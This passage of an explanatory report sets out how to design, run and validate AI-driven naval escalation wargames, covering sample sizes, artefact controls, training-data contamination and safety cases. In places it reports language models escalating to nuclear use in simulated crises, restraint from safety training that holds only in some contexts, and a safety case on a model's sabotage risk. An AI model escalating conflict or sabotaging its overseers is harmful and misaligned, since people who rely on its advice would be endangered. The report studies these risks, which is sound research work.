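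The chat records are more informative than the survey. Only one player, who had much more experience writing prompts than the others, asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning. If that is typical, most officers would accept or reject a recommendation without examining it. Six players are too few to establish this, but researchers could count such questions in any testbed that keeps chat records.

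An earlier trial shows how an assistant could bias a game without anybody intending it. Its assistants ran on Mistral 7B, a small model that often steered players towards diplomacy even when given a personality that should have made it do otherwise. A researcher who used that model to compare aggressive and peaceful advisers might wrongly conclude that an adviser's attitude doesn't matter, because both would be giving similar advice.

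The CIA game had no group playing without assistants, so it can't show whether the assistants made players more or less likely to escalate. Rautenbach has called for experiments on this kind of team under pressure. The simplest version would give duty officers the same crisis with no assistant, a cautious one or an aggressive one, and compare how often they approve the strike in each case.

### What players can't reproduce

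Few of the people who would make these decisions ever play in war games. The players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* were unusually experienced, with 56% having worked for at least fifteen years, but 71% were American and only 16% described themselves as nuclear experts. In *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports a rare exception, a CSIS exercise in July 2026 in which members of Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on US infrastructure. The shortage of senior players matters less for the first five minutes in the strait, because that part of the testbed needs duty officers, who are much easier to find than ministers.

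Players also know that nobody will die. This could make them bolder, or more careful to look responsible in front of colleagues. Groups probably restrain some of the boldness. One player in the nuclear game reported being "overruled and impeached" for pushing to use the arsenal. A testbed loses this check if it gives one person a decision that a committee would make in reality.

Games also push people to act, because players have come to deal with a crisis and the organisers hand them a list of actions. In the opening round of the CSIS games, each player had to choose three actions. Some were mild, but players could not choose to wait. Testbeds should let players do nothing, and some sessions should contain no crisis. If officers approve strikes in those sessions, the researchers have found a bias in the game, the officers or both.

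Time is the hardest constraint to overcome when adding human players. In Hogan and Brennen's example, a tabletop exercise that takes a small group at least twenty minutes runs in less than one minute with a language model. Software cannot speed up a duty officer's decisions in the same way. A thousand runs with one three-minute decision in each would take an officer fifty hours, not counting briefings or rest, and by the end the officer would be far too familiar with the scenario.

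### Using recorded decisions in fast runs

Researchers can avoid this by recording people once and reusing their decisions. Forty duty officers might each make ten decisions in real time. For each one, the testbed saves what was on the screen, the alert level, the time remaining, how long the officer took and what they decided. In a later machine-only run, the software finds a recorded decision from a similar situation, moves the simulated clock forward by the recorded delay and applies the decision. No one has to respond during these runs, so researchers can include recorded human decisions in thousands of them.

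The delay and the answer have to be drawn together. If officers who refuse a strike usually take longer than those who approve it, drawing the two separately would produce quick refusals that no real officer made. An officer who missed a three-minute deadline might have answered after four minutes or after ten, so treating the delay as exactly three minutes would give the wrong result in a test of a five-minute deadline.

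Drawing each answer independently from an average approval rate would miss the connection between one answer and the next, because people are fairly consistent. Lamparth and colleagues found that human teams that acted aggressively in the first move did so again in the second with a probability of 0.94, compared with 0.65 for teams that began by de-escalating.

Simulating officers with their average approval rate can distort the results substantially. Suppose half of Blue's officers are cautious and approve 20% of requests, while the other half are trusting and approve 90%. The average is 55%. If a night contains three requests, independent draws at that average approve all three in about 17% of runs. With one real officer on duty all night, all three would be approved in about 37% of runs, nearly always because that officer was a trusting one. All three would be refused in about 26% of runs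 instead of 9%. Using the average therefore understates how often both the most dangerous and the calmest nights occur. To avoid this, the software should pick one officer at the start of each run and use only that person's recorded decisions.

Even then, a decision recorded on another night doesn't reflect what an officer would have learned earlier in the current run. A real officer who finds out at 02:20 that the first alarm was false, for example, may distrust the next one. Unlike a recording, a real officer can also phone the port, ask for another radar sweep or think of an option that isn't on the menu. Fast runs with recorded people will therefore tend to miss the improvised ways crises sometimes end.

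The runs will also reach situations that none of the forty officers faced, especially if the AI players are good at finding unusual paths. The software should flag these runs instead of using the nearest recorded answer, and the researchers should bring officers back to play on from the new situation.

Finally, running the simulation more times doesn't add evidence about how people behave. If forty officers each faced a particular situation once and 60% gave approval, the true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%. Ten thousand runs with the rate fixed at 60% would make the escalation rate look precise, but it would still depend on that uncertain 60%. The researchers should repeat the runs with approval rates across the whole range and report how much the escalation rate changes.

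## Designing experiments and validating the testbed

Suppose Blue's navy is considering a rule. Whenever its software is about to respond to an act in one domain with an act in another, the response waits five minutes while a duty officer decides whether it should go ahead. A testbed can simulate the night in the strait with and without this rule. The comparison is useful only if nothing but the rule could explain a difference in outcomes, and the testbed resembles the real strait in the ways that matter for the rule.

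### A design for testing the delay

The rule would apply at 02:12, when the network alert is about to trigger the drones' move closer to the convoy. If the officer doesn't answer within five minutes, the reply lapses. Orders to stand down take effect without the wait, and Red has no such rule.

The delay may work differently depending on how strongly Blue's domains affect each other, what Red wants and which AI is playing, so the researchers vary all of these:

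| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Delay on Blue's cross-domain replies | None, or five minutes |
| Coupling between domains | Weak (an alert moves the drones to forty kilometres) or strong (twenty kilometres) |
| Red's objective | None stated, or to settle the dispute on Red's terms |
| Model family playing the naval staffs | One of three, each from a different company |

The design has 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 conditions, each played 50 times, for a total of 1,200 games. In each game, one model plays both naval staffs, scripts run the machines, and recordings of real officers supply the approvals. Red's objective is one of the factors varied because a single instruction of this kind caused League and Dawson's game to go nuclear.

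Running every combination lets each game count toward more than one comparison. The same 1,200 games can be split into 600 with the delay and 600 without it, or into 600 with strong coupling and 600 with weak. They can also show whether the delay helps only when coupling is strong, which separate experiments on each factor would miss. Adl and Williams planned their Greenland games this way, crossing eight models with three languages, four versions of the prompt and two sets of roles, with 20 games per combination, for a total of 3,840.

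The researchers should measure the outcome by counting any ship or aircraft that either side destroys within, say, six hours. If they count aircraft lost in the first ten minutes, a five-minute delay will almost certainly look good, because it pushes some losses past the cut-off.

The rule also combines extra time with a person's judgement, and either could lower the escalation rate. A third setting, in which replies wait five minutes and then go ahead without human review, would separate the two effects but require 600 more games.

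The researchers should write all this down before the first game. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) recommends deciding in advance what counts as one observation, when to stop collecting data and how to handle multiple comparisons. With 24 conditions, there are 276 pairs to compare, and about 14 of them would differ significantly at the usual 5% level even if none of the factors had any effect. The plan should therefore name one main comparison, here the 600 games with the delay against the 600 without.

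Testing the analysis on made-up data with a known answer also helps. Adl and Williams did this for their numerical estimates of players' preferences. The estimates were off by 56% to 106% of the range of true values, so they relied on the direction of each effect rather than its size, and on the ranking of the models.

### How many games are enough

An experiment needs about 200 games per arm to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an escalation rate of 10% from one of 20%. Each model in this design plays 200 games with the delay and 200 without, so the experiment can detect a difference of that size for each model separately. Comparing two single conditions, with 50 games each, can reliably distinguish a rate of 10% only from a rate of about 33% or higher.

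If roughly a fifth of all games escalate, the estimate of the delay's average effect from all 1,200 games has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way. The margin doubles to about 9 points when testing whether the delay helps more under strong coupling, because the comparison is between two differences, each estimated from half the games.

Small experiments give much less certain estimates. At least one player reached the tactical nuclear level in 20 of Payne's 21 games, so the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is roughly 76% to 99.9%.

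An outcome that never occurs in the games still has a confidence interval for its rate. If its true rate is *p*, the chance of not seeing it in *n* games is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 300 games without a lost ship are compatible with a true rate of about 1%, and 50 such games with a rate of about 6%. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) compared crisis games played in English and Turkish, with ten games in each language. An outcome that never occurred in one language could still have a true rate as high as 26%.

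Researchers can study rare outcomes with fewer games by splitting the path to them into stages. Suppose 10% of games lead to a disabled server, 10% of those go on to a lost aircraft, and 10% of those go on to a strike on the convoy. A strike happens in one game in a thousand. The researchers play 300 games from the start, saving each game when a server goes down. They then play 300 more from those saved points, and another 300 from the points where an aircraft is lost. These 900 games estimate the strike rate about as precisely as 11,000 ordinary ones. The true reduction is somewhat smaller, because games restarted from the same point tend to resemble each other.

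### A thousand games with one model

All these figures are based on counting each game as a separate piece of evidence. That is reasonable for claims about the three models in the experiment, but not for claims about AI systems in general. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives a parallel from network engineering, where a million data packets from one simulation run are still one experimental unit. A thousand games with one model likewise give detailed evidence of how that model behaves, but don't show how much another model would differ.

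*GYROval* (2026) applies a formula from survey statistics to language models. Here, the formula divides the total number of games by 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1) to give the equivalent number of independent games, where *n* is the number of games per model and *ρ* measures how alike one model's games are. With three models, 400 games per model and a *ρ* of only 0.05, the 1,200 games are equivalent to about 57 independent games for estimating how often AI players in general escalate. Adding a fourth model would help more than playing ten times as many games, which would raise that number only to about 60.

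The same problem affects the delay. Suppose the results look like this:

| Model | Games that escalate without the delay | With the delay | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 18% | −12 points |
| B | 25% | 15% | −10 points |
| C | 20% | 22% | +2 points |

The average change is a fall of about 7 points. Treating all 1,200 games as independent gives a 95% interval from a fall of 11 points to a fall of 2, which suggests a clear success for these three models on average. Treating the models as a sample of three widens the interval, which then runs from a fall of 25 points to a rise of 12. This wider interval is only a rough guide to what a fourth model might do, because nobody picked the three at random.

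Standard corrections for this problem need about 50 groups to work well, according to *GYROval*. With 11 to 20 models, tests that should have a 5% false-positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. There probably aren't 50 independent families of leading models, so researchers should report each model separately and limit their claims to the models they tested.

These intervals cover only the variation between simulated games, not errors that every game shares, such as a jammer with the wrong range. Every game also starts on a night with both jamming and an intrusion, and the experiment doesn't measure how common such nights are. For both reasons, the intervals can't be used to estimate how often real crises escalate.

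### Controls that expose artefacts

An artefact is a result that comes from the way the researchers built or ran the testbed and not from the situation it represents. Six controls catch most of the likely ones:

| Control | What changes | Result that reveals an artefact |
|---|---|---|
| No-crisis baseline | The convoy sails on an ordinary night, with no jamming or intrusion | The players still destroy ships or aircraft |
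| Accident rules off | Every order takes effect exactly as the player gave it | The worst outcomes disappear |
| New adjudicator | A different model or a fixed table decides what each move achieves | Results change by more than they do when the same adjudicator rules twice |
| Sides swapped | Red and Blue exchange names and turn order but keep their forces and orders | The more aggressive side changes with the name or the turn order |
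| Prompts reworded | Several versions of the prompt give the same facts | Results vary as much between wordings as they do with and without the delay |
| Links cut | One connection between simulators at a time stops carrying information | Escalation continues without the link that supposedly caused it, or changes when an irrelevant link goes |

League and Dawson say that most of the self-described analytic wargames they have reviewed lack enough control baselines. Accident rules need a control because one such rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars in Payne's tournament. The rule may be reasonable, since real accidents happen, but a rate of war that depends on it mostly reflects the accident rate the designers chose.

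In *The Shibboleth Effect*, researchers gave different models different national roles and never swapped them, so a player's aggression might come from the model or the role. They acknowledge this limitation. In the strait experiment, one model plays both sides, so swapping names and turn order is enough. If its researchers later mix models, they need to swap those too.

Lin cites a study in which models' moral judgements changed dramatically when the label "Case 1" became "(A)". The simplest precaution against such effects is to write five versions of the prompt and use each for ten of the 50 games in a condition. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) offers a more sensitive test. It gives the model a fixed history of nine escalating rounds and asks only for the tenth decision, changing nothing but the language of the prompt. Because the model can't influence the earlier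 rounds, a consistent difference in the last decision must come from the language. The same method would work for comparing two English wordings.

Cutting a link should often reduce escalation, and a reduction alone isn't evidence of an artefact. If the network alert no longer reaches the drones, they should stay at sixty kilometres and Red's air defence should have less to shoot at. If the shooting continues at the same rate, the researchers should worry, because the alert wasn't the cause.

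#### Replacing the adjudicator

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) provides the best measurements for this control. In the exercise Epstein used, a player states the odds that an action will work, the adjudicator turns them into a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die decides whether the action succeeds. He took 378 actions from nine games, kept every die roll the same, and had different adjudicators set the targets again.

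Rerunning the same AI adjudicator changed 3% to 6% of outcomes when it started from a number in the rulebook and could adjust it, and 14% to 16% when it set the number freely. The share of outcomes that changed was only about 3 percentage points higher when Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Claude Opus 5 than when the same model was rerun, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that gap. Researchers who replace an adjudicator without first rerunning the old one could easily mistake this variation between runs for a difference between models.

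A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successful actions rose by only 8 because most of the reversals cancelled out. Reversals might not cancel out in an escalation game, because a ruling that a missile hit its target affects everything that follows. If a game contains ten rulings and each has a 15% chance of changing on a rerun, about 80% of games will have at least one changed ruling. If the chance is 4%, about a third will. This difference is a good reason to give the adjudicator a rulebook, although consistent rulings can still be wrong, and Epstein didn't test which rulings were right.

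Epstein also recommends counting the rulings behind each conclusion. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and every rerun changed how often that finding appeared.

Each of the six controls requires 200 games with the delay and 200 without it. Together they add 2,400 games, twice as many as the main experiment, but without the controls the researchers can't tell whether the delay works in the strait or only in their software.

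### Verification, validation and accreditation

Even a result that passes every control may be wrong about the real strait. The US Department of Defense (DoD) requires three checks on simulations that support its decisions, which it defines in Instruction 5000.61 (DoD, 2024). Verification determines whether a simulation matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". Accreditation officially certifies that it is acceptable for a specific purpose.

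For the delay experiment, verification would include checking that a reply waits exactly five minutes of simulated time and that an order to stand down doesn't wait. Validation would include comparing the simulated jammer's effect on the coastal radar with measurements of a real one. An official might then accredit the testbed for comparing Blue's rules over six hours in this strait. The accreditation wouldn't cover estimating the chance of war next year or studying a different strait.

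A stricter manual covers simulations that replace live data in operational and live-fire tests of weapons. An escalation testbed would usually fall outside it, but several of the rules in DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) are worth adopting anyway:

- Developers may not validate a simulation with data that they used to create, fit or train it.
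- They must justify the number of live tests and simulated runs, for example by calculating how many it takes to detect a difference of a given size.
- When they link several accredited models, they must check the combination too, because models that make different assumptions can give wrong results together.
- They must report random error, which shrinks with more runs, separately from systematic error, which doesn't.

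Approval of the testbed wouldn't extend to the AI systems inside it. A separate manual, DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Some of these rules may soon change, because as of March 2026 officials planned to revise the department-wide policies on weapons testing by the end of the year. That plan is reported by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress and is tracking the department's response to its report *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025).

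### What researchers can validate now

The evidence is much better for some parts of the testbed than for others:

| Part of the testbed | Available evidence | Can researchers validate it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, jamming and aircraft | Measurements on test ranges | Yes |
| Effects of a network outage | Trials on copies of the network | Yes for Blue's networks, less so for Red's |
| Officers' reaction times | Timed sessions with duty officers | Yes, for similar officers and situations |
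| Leaders' thresholds | Speeches and a few past crises | No |
| Rival machines | Intelligence and scattered observations | Only in parts |

The rule against reusing data applies even to the easy parts. If the researchers have recorded forty officers, they could build the simulated approvals from thirty and check them against the other ten. If the testbed predicts that officers take about two minutes to answer but the ten take four, it isn't ready to test a five-minute delay.

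Researchers can build on existing military models for the physics. The U.S. Air Force's *WarMatrix* slides list event logging and traceability alongside outcomes from the AFSIM combat simulator. A log like this would let reviewers trace the loss of a drone back to the radar range and missile speed that caused it. They would still need to check those numbers against the equipment in the strait.

Instruction 5000.61 gives the Defense Intelligence Agency the final say on whether a US simulation represents foreign forces accurately, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence needed to validate Red. Under the stricter manual, a lack of live data may prevent accreditation altogether. The manual also allows developers to break a model into parts and validate each part and every connection between them. For Red, researchers could validate the range of its radar but treat its rules for opening fire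 as an assumption, and vary those rules across several versions of Red.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* that language models may make simulations harder to validate, because nobody can inspect how the models reach their decisions. They reviewed social simulations that use language models and found that most of the field had not dealt with validation adequately. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites reviews that found language-model agents drifting towards an "average persona". This drift would be a serious fault in a model of Red's leaders, since an unusual leader may be the one who starts a war.

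### Replaying historical crises

Past crises are the only direct evidence of how leaders behave when war is possible, but nearly every language model was trained on accounts of how the famous ones ended. A model playing Kennedy in October 1962 may avoid escalating because its training data included the blockade's success. Replaying that crisis to validate the model would break the rule against validating with training data.

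Telling a model to ignore an outcome it saw in training only partly removes the effect of knowing it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only what people knew before January 2023. The instruction closed 48% of the accuracy gap between questions whose answers were in the models' training data and questions whose answers weren't. On politics and geopolitics, it closed only 33%.

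The questions with known answers might have been easier, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last three months of 2024. GPT-5.1's training data ended before that period, and DeepSeek-V3.2's ended at about the end of it. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On questions covered by neither model's training data, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned later events, so reading it wouldn't have revealed the problem. Playing a leader is a different task from forecasting, but there is little reason to think that a model would be better at ignoring what it knows when playing one.

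Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *From Script to Stage*, replayed the Cuban Missile Crisis with language models and reached a peaceful but tense ending, which they count as consistent with history. This result is almost no evidence that the simulation works. The models' training data surely included accounts of the crisis, the researchers kept adjusting the inputs after seeing results, and the software added an event to bring the game back whenever it strayed from the storyline.

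A second experiment by Guo and colleagues shows that their scoring was weak too. It gave similar scores to a peaceful ending and a military clash, so it can't validate an escalation testbed. When they made the simulated Kennedy consistently hardline, the game ended in limited fighting, but its measured similarity to the real leaders' decisions fell only from 53.5 to 50.9 on one scale and from 72.5 to 66.3 on another.

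Even if a model does not know how a crisis ended, its predictions are hard to test because each crisis has only one outcome. A peaceful outcome is compatible with a testbed that predicts war in 10% of replays and with one that predicts it in 40%. Even twenty crises that all ended peacefully would be compatible with a rate of war as high as about 14%. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes a stricter approach from older simulation research, in which a model must reproduce several patterns at different levels at once. For a naval crisis, these could include how long each side took to reply, how often captains exceeded their orders and which messages the other side misunderstood.

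#### Models that don't know the ending

One way to avoid hindsight is to train a model only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has about 7 billion parameters and a knowledge cutoff of 1913. In principle, it could play the crisis of July 1914 without knowledge of the world war that followed. Its developers checked for leaks by measuring how improbable historical events were under the model. Events after the cutoff were more improbable than earlier ones, while a modern model showed little such change.

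*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a larger model trained on text from before 1930. Its developers avoided modern AI tools when converting scanned pages to text, because those tools can insert present-day facts.

Models trained only on historical text are still weak players. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the years from 1831 to 1930. Those trained only on historical text did best when the test measured the probability they assigned to the right answer, but commercial models did better when models had to write their own answers. None was fully persuasive. A model trained only on text up to 1913 also has no information about drones or computer networks, so researchers could use it to study how a simulated government reasons about mobilisation but not how Blue's officers treat a network alert.

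Another way is to use crises that happened after the model's training ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) did this with the early stages of the 2026 Middle East conflict, recording models' predictions while the outcome was still unknown. Researchers who try this later can't rely on the developer's stated cutoff date, because a model's knowledge can extend a few months past it, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). The release date is a safer limit, provided nobody has since added newer information to the model's instructions. But few suitable crises occur each year, and each new model makes some of them unusable.

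Blue's navy could collect more data from ordinary patrols. Before each month, the researchers would seal the testbed's predictions of how often Red will jam the radar, how close the ships will come and how long officers will take to respond to alerts. They would then compare the predictions with the patrol records and correct the testbed, much like the "predict, live test, refine" loop in DoD's stricter manual. A testbed that can't predict ordinary patrols is unlikely to predict a crisis, although peaceful patrols can't reveal what limits Red's leaders would set.

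## Reporting results to policymakers

The minister who decides on the five-minute delay will probably read one page about the experiment and remember one sentence. Researchers therefore need to know which claims their results can support.

### Claims a testbed can and can't support

| Kind of claim | Example from the strait | Can a testbed support it? |
|---|---|---|
| An escalation path exists in the modelled system | Jamming and a network intrusion on the same night can end with Red shooting down drones | Yes |
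| One safeguard did better than another across the tested conditions | Stopping at forty kilometres led to fewer aircraft lost in the first five minutes against all four versions of Red | Yes, for those conditions |
| A particular assumption drives the result | The choice of rule depends on whether Red's air defence can fire without approval | Yes |
| The probability of war | There is an 18% chance of war in the strait this year | No |
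| What a named adversary will do | Red's navy will back down if Blue holds its drones at forty kilometres | No |
| A system is safe | Blue's network defence won't cause an escalation | No |

A single run can prove that an escalation path exists in the model if researchers can repeat the result and it still appears after they control for artefacts. The model may still be wrong about the strait, but engineers can now check whether the real network defence would treat a radar outage and an intrusion as one event.

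NSI's main finding from its Arctic game was that AI can produce "sustained and effective adversary behavior" that puts human decision-makers under pressure. One game can show that this is possible but not that it usually happens, and a busy reader may not notice the difference.

*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) is a good example to follow when comparing safeguards. It put three AI agents in a very simple game and changed only the rule that allocates the consequences among them, so any difference in results could be attributed to that rule. It limits its findings to the seven model versions tested.

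Adl and Williams give an example of an assumption driving a result. All eight of their models escalated more when the prompt framed the Greenland crisis around coercion. They argue that bad prompts and random noise can't fully explain the escalation. Noise is unlikely to push eight models in the same direction, but the framing is part of the prompt, so the experiment mostly shows how much that one assumption matters.

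Running more games cannot establish the probability of war, because researchers choose the starting scenario and design Red. Games also cannot certify a system as safe, because it may behave differently under conditions that weren't tested. GPT-5.2 held back in all of Payne's games without a deadline but used nuclear weapons in games that had one, so a safety certificate based only on the first group would have been wrong. Payne suggests that safety training may create restraint that depends on the context.

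The tested version of a model may also differ from the one in service. According to Sky News' *AI willing to go nuclear in wargames, study finds*, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, expected AI companies to supply models without the guardrails in their commercial versions. A test of the commercial version would provide little assurance about a version without those guardrails.

### Rewriting a briefing sentence

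Suppose the delay experiment produces the invented results given earlier, in which 25% of games escalate without the delay and about 18% with it. An official drafts this sentence for the minister:

> Testing shows that a five-minute human check cuts the risk of war with Red by a quarter.

The results support something longer:

> In 1,200 simulated games that each covered one night and began with jamming and a network intrusion, at least one side destroyed a ship or aircraft in about 18% of games with a five-minute delay and 25% without it. The delay made such losses less common with two of the three AI models that played the naval staffs, and made no clear difference with the third.

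The draft described the loss of a ship or aircraft as a war, and presented a share of simulated crises as a real-world risk. It credited the human check with the improvement, although the waiting time alone might have produced it. It also obscured the third model's results, which matter if the navy's own assistant runs on that model. The statistical interval should go in the next sentence, with a note that it doesn't cover mistakes in the model of Red.

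Limits like these can disappear from a summary even when the original researchers state them. Rivera and colleagues warned that analysts could extrapolate only to a limited extent from their games. The abstract of *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), Stanford HAI's policy brief on the same experiment, describes the aim as evaluating the risks of language models "in high-stakes military and diplomatic decision-making". A reader who stopped at the abstract wouldn't know that the models were running invented countries.

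### Data about models or data about conflict

Some critics doubt that games between language models are evidence about conflict at all. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, describe wargames as a method for studying human judgement under uncertainty and pressure. The most useful findings are often how and why players reached a decision, which the players explain in the debrief. On this view, a game without people is a category error because it treats a wargame as a search for the best strategy. Its results are data about language models and have little bearing on the human behaviour behind wars.

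Panda and Reddie also give a reason to expect models to misjudge leaders. Governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence works only if opponents believe the threat. Leaders voice their doubts in private meetings, and records of these rarely become training data. A model trained on the public statements may therefore play a president as more resolute than any real one. Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible explanation, since nobody can trace a model's move back to the text that caused it.

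League and Dawson accept that games between models reveal much more about the models than about how people would fight, but reply that people won't make all the decisions. They want to widen the definition of a wargame to cover any decision-maker, and they argue that a state gains an advantage from knowing what its own models and its rival's will advise. Militaries are already using AI to support command. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), NATO announced in August 2026 that its Maven Smart System was fully operational, and its headquarters had used Maven in exercises to speed up decisions.

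Both sides are right about different participants in the crisis. Blue's software disables the server, the drones follow standing orders and Red's air defence fires, all without anyone's approval, so data about machines describes the conflict itself for those three minutes. Red's president is a person, so Panda and Reddie's objection applies in full to a language model playing that part. The duty officer's assistant might be a language model, but League and Dawson's reply works only if the researchers test the assistant the navy has installed, with the navy's instructions.

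Such a test may expose a weakness in the model. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. The model seems to have been reproducing history. A navy would want to know that about its AI assistant, but nobody should treat the invasion as a forecast.

### Requiring a safety case

In a 2026 paper, Glenn Matlin and Mark Riedl argue for a much stricter standard, under which no wargame using a language model should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. Both had worked on Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues' 2025 review of 100 unclassified studies, *Shall We Play a Game? Language Models for Open-ended Wargames*, which described language models as rapidly approaching expert skill at strategic planning and made recommendations for using them in wargames.

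A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It is auditable if an outsider can check the evidence. Industries such as nuclear power have used safety cases for decades. Matlin and Riedl think open-ended wargames are useful today for stress-testing AI agents that influence decisions. A game can expose a failure, but they don't accept a game or an ordinary benchmark as a safety case.

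They name five failure modes. In the strait, these could look like this:

| Failure mode | Possible example | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Decision laundering | The navy had already chosen the twenty-kilometre rule and cites the testbed as its reason | Who set the question, prompts and settings, and when |
| Adjudication opacity | Nobody can explain why the adjudicator ruled that a missile hit | Saved rulings, with the odds or rule behind each |
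| Role collapse | The model playing Red's captain starts to reason like a neutral analyst | Transcripts from people and models, with the labels removed |
| Escalation-through-adjudication | A radio warning becomes a "confrontation" in the adjudicator's account | A second adjudicator's rulings on the same orders |
| Failure of strategic imagination | No player thinks of phoning the port | What human players did in the same situation |

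The closest precedent suggests that a safety case is possible but takes a lot of work. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) discusses Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. The analysis took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and produced 60 pages covering nine representative routes to catastrophic harm. Working on a real deployment also exposed constraints that had not come up in hypothetical exercises.

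A testbed for one naval rule needs a much narrower argument, namely that its results won't mislead the minister about the choice between two rules. Auditors could get decent evidence on the first four failure modes in the table. Strategic imagination is much harder to audit, because researchers can show that they searched widely and brought in human players, but not that they considered every option. No wargame, including those between people, could meet a standard that required ruling out missing options. Researchers could probably make a safety case that supports only a limited comparison, provided they acknowledge that options may be missing.

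*Institutional Red-Teaming* attaches to any certification a duty to re-certify, because new model versions may behave differently. If a safety case takes six months and the model changes after three, the case is out of date by the time it is finished. Using one version of the model throughout the study avoids this, as long as the navy uses the same version.

Wargames between people have influenced policy without meeting any such standard. The 1983 US wargame Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, and Rautenbach thinks it helped persuade US policymakers that they could not keep a nuclear war limited. Its lesson was probably right, though it was only one game. Matlin and Riedl could answer that officials could question the players in Proud Prophet about their reasons. A thousand AI games also look more scientific than one human game, so more people may believe a mistaken result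 from them.

### The case for faster adoption

Supporters of faster AI adoption think that too much caution also has drawbacks. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), an article on a wargaming practitioner's blog, compares the field to France in 1940, which had more tanks than Germany but spread them thinly among its infantry. Human games are expensive, so a sponsor usually gets one or two runs with one group of players. AI can play the scenario thousands of times beforehand, so that the players can spend their time on the cases that matter most.

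Rautenbach wants governments to fund experimental wargames now, while the results can still shape policy, because most of what we know about AI and nuclear crises rests on theory and historical analogy. There are good reasons to do this. Withholding results from imperfect testbeds doesn't keep AI out of military headquarters, and ministers have to decide about the delay with or without experimental evidence.

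The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) provides some evidence on how to adopt the tools, from a wargame held in November 2025. AI playing alone produced a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. When people and AI then played together, the AI was good at teaching the rules but weak at applying them accurately. Compliance improved significantly when the organisers put the rules into a structured format, although the centre gives no figures.

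In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that language models will ever match professionals at running matrix wargames, in which players argue about what their actions would achieve. Human players bring grudges, preferences and bad memories, which also affect real decisions. This is a good objection to having AI play a cabinet, but a weak one to having it draft scenarios. Panda and Reddie themselves want language models to write scenarios, prepare answers to players' questions and search debriefs for patterns. Governments could adopt AI quickly for preparing games and searching for escalation paths, and be much slower to let its results decide rules of engagement.

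### Millennium Challenge 2002

Sponsors can distort an exercise even when no AI is involved. In the summer of 2002, the US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, which cost about $250 million and involved more than 13,000 people. The blue force tested new ideas about fast, networked warfare in the Persian Gulf against a red force led by the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper. Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier so that Blue could not intercept them. As Blue's fleet approached, Red struck first with cruise missiles and small boats, and sank sixteen simulated warships, including an aircraft carrier.

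The control team refloated the fleet and carried on. This was reasonable, because thousands of troops were taking part in live exercises and stopping would have wasted their time. But the control team then restricted Red by telling Van Riper's staff to leave air-defence radars where Blue could destroy them and not to shoot at aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. Van Riper gave up command of Red partway through, and Blue won.

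The command had said beforehand that Red would be free to win, and senior officers later denied rigging the exercise. But in a report made public only years later, the command conceded that limits on Red's free play had scripted the ending and ensured Blue's victory.

Restarting a game from a saved point is normal in a testbed, but presenting the restricted game as a fair test of Blue's ideas misled people. An honest summary would have said that Red sank sixteen ships when it could act freely, and that Blue won after the control team imposed a list of restrictions.

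A sponsor could restrict an AI red player far more easily than a human one, who might resign in protest. Adding a line to the prompt, removing an option from the menu or increasing the escalation penalty would be enough. Researchers should therefore record every restriction on Red, with the name of the person who asked for it, in a log the sponsor can't edit. They should also run the games with and without each restriction.

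Turn Zero's blog post *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026) leaves it to people to tell the sponsor about unwelcome results, separate real insight from artefacts and work out what the sponsor wants to know. In the blogger's experience, the question a sponsor asks at the first meeting usually isn't the one that matters.

### Measurements for four policy choices

A testbed is most useful to a minister when each measurement bears on something that the government can change.

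| Policy | What to measure | How a good result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before automatic replies | Share of games that cross each threshold over several hours | The losses just happen later, after the measurement ends |
| Limit on automatic replies in another domain | Activity in all three domains, reported separately | Players switch to a domain that the limit doesn't cover |
| Human approval | How often officers approve correct and incorrect recommendations, and how often they miss the deadline | Officers approve nearly everything |
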